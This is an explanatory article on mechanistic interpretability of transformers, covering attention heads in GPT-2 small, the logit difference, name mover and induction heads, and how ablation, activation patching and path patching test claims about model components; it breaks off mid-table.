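# Testing what model components do by intervention, and judging published interpretability claims

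## Attention heads and how a language model uses them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing its internal parts. Researchers typically make claims about one part, for example that head 9 in layer 9 of a certain model copies a person's name to the end of a sentence. They test such claims mainly by intervention, which means switching the part off or overwriting it while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. The strength of the evidence for a claim depends on which intervention was used. Companies and academic groups publish many of these claims, but outsiders can repeat only some of the interventions.

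Attention heads are units inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current large language models. They copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Researchers made progress in understanding them sooner than they did with MLP layers, the other main kind of component.

### From text to scores

A GPT language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a score for each token that could come next. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It first looks up each token in a table that holds 768 numbers per token. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that the model uses the same table at the end to turn 768 numbers into a score for each token.

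Much of what researchers know about attention heads comes from studying one type of sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model makes its prediction at the last of the prompt's 14 tokens, "to". Before the first layer, the 768 numbers at that position encode only the word "to" and its place in the sentence, with no information about Mary.

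Those numbers are the beginning of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of ordinary artificial neurons), and each updates the stream by addition:

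new stream = old stream + the outputs of the 12 heads + the output of the MLP

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It does no computing of its own. An MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform what is already at "to" but cannot bring in information from "Mary". Only heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, which can learn only facts about adjacent pairs of tokens, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

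After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at each position (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the output table, or unembedding. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Because all layers write into the same vector, one can also apply the unembedding at an intermediate layer, a method called the logit lens. In GPT-2, the middle layers often yield a sensible guess at the next word, which later layers refine. When the right answer is a rare word from earlier in the text, it may become the top guess only in the last few layers. Uninterpretable output is weak evidence that a layer lacks information. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a variant that learns a correction for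 each layer gives interpretable results there, so the vector held information in a form that the plain unembedding could not read.

### What one head computes

Four matrices define a head, and they work in pairs. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on. The query matrix W_Q turns the stream at the current position into a short vector, the query. The key matrix W_K turns the stream at the current position and each earlier one into a vector of the same size, the key for that position. Each position's match score is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the query. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1.

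The value and output matrices determine what the head writes. W_V compresses the stream at each source position into a value vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), and W_O expands it to the full 768. In symbols, with x_j for the stream at position j and A_ij for the weight that position i puts on position j:

head output at position i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues treat each pair as a single matrix. The query-key (QK) matrix determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) matrix determines what it writes if it attends there. They found that if a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV matrix acts only on "keep", whichever word the head is attending from.

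The analysis covers small models with no MLPs and at most two layers. The formula also holds for heads in deeper models, but there a head reads a stream that already contains the output of earlier heads, which can change its queries, keys and values. So the matrices of a layer-9 head are not enough to predict where it will attend in a given sentence.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that heads within a layer operate independently and that their outputs add. Programmers usually stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. This is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. Without this additivity, it would make little sense to speak of what a single head contributes.

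As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head at the final "to" attends to only two tokens, "Mary" and the first "John". Its query is (2, 1, 0, 1), the key at "Mary" is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the key at "John" is (0, 1, 3, −1). The dot products are 4 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0. The OV matrix copies, so its output from "Mary" adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and its output from "John" adds 3 to the logit of "John".

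| Source token | Match score | Attention weight | Added to the "Mary" logit | Added to the "John" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 | 0 |
| John | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 |

The head adds 2.64 to "Mary" and 0.36 to "John", which puts "Mary" ahead by 2.28. If we shrink the vector from "Mary" to a tenth of its length and keep the attention weights the same, the head adds only 0.26 to "Mary" but still adds 0.36 to "John". It then raises the wrong name slightly more than the right one, even though 88% of its attention is still on "Mary".

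### The logit difference

That gap, called the logit difference, is the usual measure for prompts of this type. It is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such prompts. Scores of 16.00 for "Mary" and 12.44 for "John", for example, would give that difference. Since softmax exponentiates the scores, a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

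The measure suits the model because logits are sums of contributions, so we can calculate how much of the 3.56 comes directly from a given head. Anything that raises all logits equally cancels out. This breakdown is not quite exact, because the final normalisation rescales the whole residual stream before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues left that rescaling out of some of their head-by-head scores because they found that approximations of it were complicated and gave similar results.

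The logit difference also ignores every token except "Mary" and "John". The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens, including "John". A fall in the logit difference may mean that the logit for "Mary" fell or that the logit for "John" rose.

### Head addresses

Researchers name a head by its layer and its place in that layer, counting from zero. L9H9, which Wang and colleagues write as 9.9, is the tenth head of the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, and the model's 144 heads run from L0H0 to L11H11. Others use pairs, such as (10, 2) and (19, 14) in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). A label identifies a head only within a particular model. GPT-2 small has no layer 19, and its head 10.2 is unrelated to the (10, 2) in that paper.

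A head's layer number carries some information, since a head can use only what earlier layers have written, but its number within the layer is arbitrary. Head outputs are summed, so swapping heads 3 and 9 of a layer, along with their matrices, would not change the model's behavior. Which head learns which function depends on the random numbers that training started from. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, checked this on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using Pythia, a family of open models with nine differently seeded versions at each of four sizes. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every version, after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and in layer 4 in others.

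Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked the question more generally. They trained small GPT-style models from new random starts, 50 times for each of the smaller designs and five times for each version of GPT-2 small, and looked for the closest match to each head in the same layer of the other copies. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best match ranged from 1.0 in the most stable layer to about 0.70 in the least stable, near the middle. The residual stream was more alike across copies than the heads were, but the team measured its similarity differently, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Both studies matched heads by their attention weights, and neither tested whether matching heads also write the same output.

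A statement about L9H9 therefore describes only the GPT-2 small weights that OpenAI released. Someone who retrained the model from scratch would have to search for a head with the same function, and might find it at a different layer or head number, or not at all.

### From attention maps to interventions

Attention weights are easy to plot, and for some years many researchers treated these plots, called attention maps, as explanations. They assumed that the model had relied on the words with the most weight. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly on recurrent networks that classify texts. The weights agreed only loosely with other measures of which words mattered. On film reviews, their rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace could also often find a very different set of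 weights that did not change the prediction. In one negative review, the network's attention fell on "waste", and moving the weight to "was" left the output at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that trained parts of the network compute the attention weights, so overwriting them by hand, one review at a time, does not produce a rival model that would have attended that way. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not refute the first. They found that some of the test tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, fixing all weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960. But the learned weights did carry information, since a simple word-by-word classifier for diabetes records scored 0.753 with them and 0.404 with equal weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered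 the weights in trained classifiers and observed the effect on predictions. They reached an intermediate conclusion, that attention predicts importance, but noisily.

The dispute does not carry over directly to transformers. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, it mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 heads that feed into one another. But the problem in the worked example, a large weight on a small vector, also occurs in transformers. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found it in BERT, an earlier transformer, whose heads put heavy weight on a separator token but take very little from it. In newer models, heads do the same with the first token of the text. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, across five open-weight models,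 the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times smaller than is typical for the same head.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, improve on raw attention weights by multiplying each one by the length of the vector it scales and by how far that vector points in the direction of the layer's total output. To compare four ways of ranking tokens, they removed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Raw attention weights performed worst, even when the heavily attended first token was excluded.

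However, all such measures stop at the output of the attention layer, so they cannot show what later layers do with it or whether the answer would have been different without it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a model is told not to use a certain word. The average attention on the forbidden word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed.

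To find out whether a head matters to an answer, researchers therefore remove its output (ablation) or replace it with the head's output on a different prompt (patching), then measure how the logit difference changes. Attention maps are still useful for forming hypotheses. Wang and colleagues noticed that L9H9 and two other heads attend strongly to "Mary" from the final "to". They hypothesized that these heads, which they called name mover heads, copy the name they attend to, and then tested this in separate experiments.

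## What a description of an attention head claims

Researchers usually summarize those experiments in one sentence, "L9H9 is a name mover head." That sentence combines six claims, any one of which could be false even if the other five are true.

| Part of the description | For L9H9 | How it alone could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, with the weights OpenAI released | In a retrained copy, another head does the job |
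| Location | Head 9 of layer 9, at the last token | The head does the job at a different position |
| Inputs | Sentences with two names, one of them repeated | The head works for some sentence patterns only |
| What it reads | The names earlier in the sentence, mainly the right one | The head attends mostly to verbs or places |
| What it writes | A vector that raises the logit of the name it attends to | The vector lowers that logit |
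| Effect on a measure | A larger logit difference | The head raises both names equally |

Wang and colleagues have separate evidence for what the three name movers read and what they write. The heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test what they write, the team used the OV matrix to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation ignores the actual attention weights, so the result would be the same even if a head never attended to a name.

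Some heads in GPT-2 small fit only part of the description. L10H7 and L11H10 have attention maps like that of the name mover L9H9, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. The model also has backup name movers, which copy the right name to the output only when the regular name movers are switched off, so whether the last claim in the table holds for them depends on whether the regular name movers are on.

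Whether a head has an effect also depends on the measure. A head that raised the logits of both names equally would make "Mary" more probable but leave the logit difference unchanged, so one researcher could correctly report that it affects the prediction and another that it has no effect.

The location is also narrower than the label suggests. A head runs at every token position, so L9H9 runs 14 times on the example sentence, and the description covers only its run at the final "to". Wang and colleagues' full explanation of the task involves 26 heads, but only 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

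### Function, activity, importance and purpose

Calling L9H9 a "name mover" is a claim about its function. Philosophers of science have long argued about what "function" means, and the account that fits model components best is in *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). *Functional Analysis* defines a part's function as what it contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. In GPT-2 small, the capacity we want to explain is completing these sentences with the right name. We break it into simpler capacities (finding the names, ruling out the repeated one, and outputting the one that is left) and look for the parts that supply each. L9H9 contributes to outputting the remaining name.

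A head's function is what it contributes to a stated capacity, on stated inputs, by reading certain information and writing certain information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise recommend describing both what makes a component active and what it changes downstream. The function we assign depends on the capacity we want to explain. A heart pumps blood and makes sounds, for example, but only the pumping helps to explain circulation.

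A head's activity is what it does on a given input, such as where it attends. Two heads can attend alike but have opposite functions, as name movers and negative name movers do.

A head's importance is how much removing it lowers the model's performance. Cummins uses the kidneys to show that a part can have a function without being necessary. The left kidney removes waste from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney can live without it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem in models. If two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one. A head's importance therefore depends partly on the rest of the model. Importance also doesn't reveal function. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, points out that removing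 heads one at a time shows which ones are worth studying but not why they matter.

Purpose here means the reason training produced the head. Cummins distinguishes it from function with the example of a sundial. A block of stone falls from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and for centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. Casting that shadow is now the stone's function, but this does not explain how the stone got there. Explaining how a head arose requires studying training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did so for a simplified transformer that learns to complete repeated patterns. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the head that completes the patterns. The time the head takes to appear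 grows with the square of the input's length. These results would not help establish what a particular head in GPT-2 small does.

Wang and colleagues guess that the purpose of negative name movers is to make the model's predictions less confident, which would avoid large penalties during training when those predictions are wrong. Even if this guess is wrong, L10H7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

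A claim about function is a causal claim, so it needs a causal test. James Woodward and other philosophers hold that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains "in the right way" with two cases. In the first, barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure drives both, so moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. In the second, patients given an ineffective drug recover faster because receiving treatment helps them, so the intervention affects recovery by a route other than the drug. A proper intervention is "surgical", meaning it can change the effect only through the supposed cause.

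A head's attention map may correlate with the right answer even if the head doesn't help produce it. Removing the head can also mislead researchers. If they replace its output with a value that later layers never normally receive, the model may fail because of the strange value and not because the name the head would have supplied is missing.

Many parts of a model affect an answer without belonging to the mechanism that produces it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a stricter condition, which he called mutual manipulability. Changing the part must change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour must change what the part does. For L9H9, overwriting the head's output should change the logit difference, and changing the names in the sentence should change what the head writes. A head that wrote the same vector on every prompt would fail the second half of this test, even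 though removing that vector could do real damage if later layers depended on it.

### Induction heads

Wang and colleagues devised the name mover label for one task in one model. The induction head has a more general definition, which researchers can apply to any transformer whose attention weights and head outputs they can record. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties. Take a text of the form A B ... A, in which A and B stand for any two tokens:

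- Prefix matching: at the second A, the head attends to B, the token that came after A last time.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of B.

The head must show both properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In ordinary prose, a head could pass by attending to any earlier word that would fit well next. In a random sequence, no token fits better than another, so only the repetition can guide the head.

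Olsson and colleagues score each property. For prefix matching, they run the model on 25 random tokens repeated four times and average the share of attention the head gives to the tokens an induction head should attend to. For copying, they calculate how much the head's output directly raises each token's logit and take the attended token's share of the total. They rescale this share to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, where it raises only the attended token's logit.

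The scores form a continuum, so the label depends on the chosen cutoff. Olsson and colleagues present three induction heads from a 13-billion-parameter model. All three have high prefix-matching scores, between 0.75 and 0.94, but their copying scores are 0.89, 0.69 and 0.20. The head with 0.20 also matches words between English, French and German, which the definition does not cover. In their larger models, they also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads, which are not induction heads, attend to the expected token and lower its score, as the negative name movers do.

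In small models without MLPs, researchers have worked out from the weights how induction heads operate. Two heads in different layers take part. Suppose the text is "Dr Okafor was late, so Dr", and treat each word as one token:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Okafor" it copies "Dr" into the residual stream. The stream there now holds "Okafor" and, in a separate set of directions, a record that "Dr" came before it.
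2. In a later layer, at the second "Dr", the induction head computes a query from the current token, "Dr".
3. The induction head's key matrix reads the record of the preceding token and largely ignores the token itself. The key at "Okafor" therefore matches the query, and the head attends there.
4. The head's OV matrix copies "Okafor", which raises that token's logit.

The first step is necessary because a match score depends only on the residual stream at two positions. Without the previous token head, the stream at "Okafor" contains no information about "Dr", so the induction head has nothing to match. A model with a single layer therefore cannot form induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues found none in theirs.

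They then changed the architecture to supply the missing step. In the modified models, each head blends the key at position j with the key at the position before it, in a proportion σ(α) that training sets:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

Early in training, ordinary models with two or more layers suddenly become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, but one-layer models do not. With the blended keys, one-layer models improved in this way too, and two-layer models did so earlier in training. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models fail to improve because they lack access to the preceding token. It is weaker evidence that induction heads account for the same improvement in large models, where other mechanisms may form at the same time.

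GPT-2 seems to have a second way of producing the same behaviour. At the second "Dr", a head in an earlier layer attends back to the first "Dr" and copies its position in the text. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Heads that work this way and heads that use the four steps above both meet the definition. Calling a head an induction head is therefore a claim about its behaviour on repeated tokens, not about how the head produces it. Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioural definition because reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs.

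### Lesions of a microprocessor

Biologists were debating whether damaging a part reveals its function long before researchers removed attention heads. Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues trying to understand a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the story, in which the biologists collect a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each and listen for odd noises.

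Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the two researchers could compare what the method suggested with the truth. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to one too many.)

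No transistor on the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, although the usual logic would label some of those 186 as Donkey Kong transistors. Each one belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, that a particular game happens to need to start. Jonas and Kording do not expect the result to carry over to other games. Recording activity also misled them. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting it.

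Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on, so some of the failures may have come from the false signal this created rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal signal. A cleaner lesion would avoid this problem, but it still would not show that a transistor is part of an adder.

The objection holds against any claim based on removal alone. If all we knew about L9H9 was that the logit difference falls when it is removed, "name mover" would be no better founded than "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording leave open the possibility of understanding the chip. They suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that adders exist.

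Researchers who study language models can compare prompts that differ only in the information at issue, such as which names appear, so that a change in the answer reflects that information and not the whole task of producing English. They can also start from a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every description of a component as a hypothesis and testing its predictions about new interventions. A demanding test is to build a replacement part from the description and see whether the network still works. Researchers have done this with simple, handmade replacements for curve-detecting neurons in an image model.

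*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a removal experiment that started from a hypothesis. The researchers identified the induction heads in three models, then set all their outputs to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm, so the failure was not just due to the number of heads removed. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so they cannot be its only means of doing the task.

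Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replacement test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group worked with two-layer models without MLPs. They replaced a head's attention pattern with the ideal pattern its description predicts, and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For the previous token head, the ideal pattern recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple version of the A B ... A rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the loss therefore comes from attention that the improved rule does not capture. The test left the heads' OV matrices in place, so it checked the description of where each head attends but not of what it writes.

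## Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation, activation patching and path patching each replace a value inside a running model and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. The result depends on the replacement value and on which later components it can affect.

### Ablation

Suppose we want to remove what L9H9 contributes on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". We run the model, overwrite the head's output at the final "to", let the later layers run as usual, and measure the logit difference again. Researchers commonly use one of three replacements.

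| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What would the model do if the head wrote nothing? |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of reference prompts | What would the model do if the head wrote the same thing on every prompt? |
| Resampled | The head's output on another prompt | What would the model do if this head alone had read a different sentence? |

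Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary. Suppose a head adds 10 in some direction on every prompt, plus or minus 1 depending on the name. Later layers may rely on the constant 10. Zeroing the head removes that constant along with the part that depends on the name, so most of the damage may be unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

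Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes whatever varies, so the choice of reference prompts matters. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

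The average of a head's outputs may be a vector that the head never produces on a real prompt. Resampling avoids this, but it brings in details of the other prompt. If that prompt mentions Alice, the head may raise the logit of "Alice". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which replaces the head's output with the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

### Activation patching

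Resampled ablation is one form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation recorded in another. The prompts for the two runs should match except for the information at issue. For the name task, the procedure can go like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John".
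3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered stream.
4. Measure how far the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", has moved back towards its clean value.

This direction, often called denoising, tests whether one clean activation is enough to restore the clean answer in a run on the corrupted prompt. The reverse direction, noising, replaces one activation in a run on the clean prompt with its corrupted version and tests whether the model still gives the clean answer.

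The matched prompts let researchers choose which information to test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Ablating a component could spoil the answer whether the component handles English, landmarks or statements about places. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language.

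Patching cannot detect a component that behaves the same way on both prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, however much the model depends on them.

Researchers can patch anything from the whole residual stream at one position down to a single neuron. They can also patch selected directions within an activation, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that these patches can mislead.

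### The recovery score

To compare patches, researchers put the result on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means the patch left the corrupted run's result unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In the invented example below, the clean run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run has −3, so the denominator is 6.

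| Patch into the corrupted run | Patched logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −3.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 4.5 / 6 = 0.75 |
| Heads B and C | 3.6 | 6.6 / 6 = 1.10 |
| Head D | −4.2 | −1.2 / 6 = −0.20 |
| A patch that makes both names equally likely | 0 | 3 / 6 = 0.50 |

A score below 0 means that restoring the clean activation made the result worse. Patching a negative name mover would give such a score, because its corrupted output lowers the logit of "John", which favors "Mary", while its clean output lowers the logit of "Mary".

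Scores above 1 often arise because a patched run mixes clean and corrupted activations. If we restore several heads that raise "Mary" but leave the negative name movers at their corrupted outputs, the run gets the clean prompt's boost to "Mary" without its suppression. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can seem to have more than fully explained a behaviour. A small denominator can also produce extreme scores. If the clean and corrupted results were 3.0 and 2.8, a patch that added 0.4 would score 2.

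The last row of the table is a false positive. The patch scores 0.5 because it removed the model's preference for "John", not because it supplied any information about Mary. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this, since the "John" logit would have fallen and the "Mary" logit need not have risen.

### Two heads, either or both

In a toy example, two heads, A and B, each send a signal to a later component on the clean prompt and send nothing on the corrupted one. The component produces a logit difference of either 4 or 0. In one version of the model, it produces 4 if it receives a signal from at least one head. In another, it produces 4 only if it receives both signals.

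| Run | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A's corrupted output inserted | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A's clean output inserted | 4 | 0 |
| Clean, with both corrupted outputs inserted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with both clean outputs inserted | 4 | 4 |

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour in one model, while another model needs both. In the first model, removing A has no effect, but restoring A alone fully recovers the behaviour. In the second, removing A eliminates the behaviour, and restoring A alone has no effect. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would call A unimportant in one of the models, although A does the same thing in both.

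Researchers usually call a component necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back. Both claims depend on the rest of the run. "A is necessary" means that the clean run fails without A's clean output when every other component responds as it normally would. "A is sufficient" means that adding A's clean output to the corrupted run restores the behaviour, given everything that run still provides, such as the grammar of the sentence and the prediction that a name comes next.

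Even a head that passes the restoration test may perform only the last step of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean activation fully restores the answer, even if the early head's output is not restored, because that activation already reflects the head's output on the clean prompt. Restoring only the early head's output has no effect, because the corrupted prompt lacks "Peace".

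Recent papers still draw the conclusions that the toy case rules out. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, says that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But when both heads are needed, restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged even though A holds half of the information. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to decide which heads of a model should keep full attention and which can use a kind that needs less computation. It describes a head as dispensable if inserting its corrupted output makes a negligible difference. When either head suffices, both meet that description, yet removing both would destroy the behaviour.

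*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general version for an idealized model. Whether patching one component flips a decision depends on how much its signal differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on a different quantity. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. When several components are redundant, patching any one of them can flip the decision even though ablating any one cannot.

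Real heads fall between these extremes, since backup heads usually make up for only part of a removed head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the effect visible. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to remove or restore heads together, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, not counting larger groups.

### Path patching

When we overwrite a head's output, the change reaches the logits by several routes. Part of it goes directly along the residual stream, and the rest passes through later heads, whose outputs change because they read the altered stream. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect of all these routes.

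Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the distinction between direct and indirect effects to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates a chosen route. To measure the direct effect of head h on the logits, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
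2. Run a prompt with three unrelated names and store the output of h.
3. Run the original prompt again, insert the new output of h, and hold every other head at its output from step 1. MLPs still recompute.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of step 1.

The outputs of later heads cannot change, so any change in the logits must have reached them without passing through those heads. A change that passes through an MLP still counts as direct under this definition. The same method can trace the effect of h on a particular receiver, such as the query of L9H9. Here, step 3 yields the query that L9H9 would have computed. The researchers insert that query into a further run on the original prompt and let all layers after L9H9 run normally.

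Suppose, in another invented example, that the logit difference is 3.0 and replacing an early head's output lowers it to 1.0. Patching only the direct route lowers it to 2.5, and patching only the route through a later head lowers it to 1.5. The total effect is then −2.0, of which −0.5 is direct and −1.5 is indirect. The direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total, because the later layers are not linear. Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did so for gender bias, and called this surprising.

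Activation patching measures a component's total effect unless the experimenter freezes every later component. Tan and colleagues incorrectly write that it measures the direct effect. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through a later head has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or partly cancels it.

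Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching three heads, the name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, increased it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Their idea is to write the network out so that each route has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that both add to a residual stream:

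output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route. If we label the copies, the formula becomes

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ writes, we change x₃ to a different input and leave the other copies alone. If the output stays the same, that route does not matter on the inputs tested.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to check the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They kept only the routes in that account: the current token to the query, the attended token to the value, and the previous token head to the key. They then compared the patched model's loss with the original's, token by token. On their scale, 100% means the two losses always match, 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and a worse account can score below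 0%. The standard account scored 28.2%. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads also receive a transformed copy of the same token. Adding those routes raised the score to 48.6%. The score for the query rose most, from 48.7% to 72.6%, followed by the score for the value, from 64.1% to 86.2%. The score for the key barely rose, which suggests that the induction heads also use tokens earlier than the previous one.

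### Choices that change the result

A patching experiment involves several choices that have nothing to do with the head under study. The corrupted prompt is the most important, since patching can only trace what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda set out what different corruptions of a name sentence can reveal. For a clean prompt of the form "Mary and John … John", they include:

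| Corrupted names | What has changed | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
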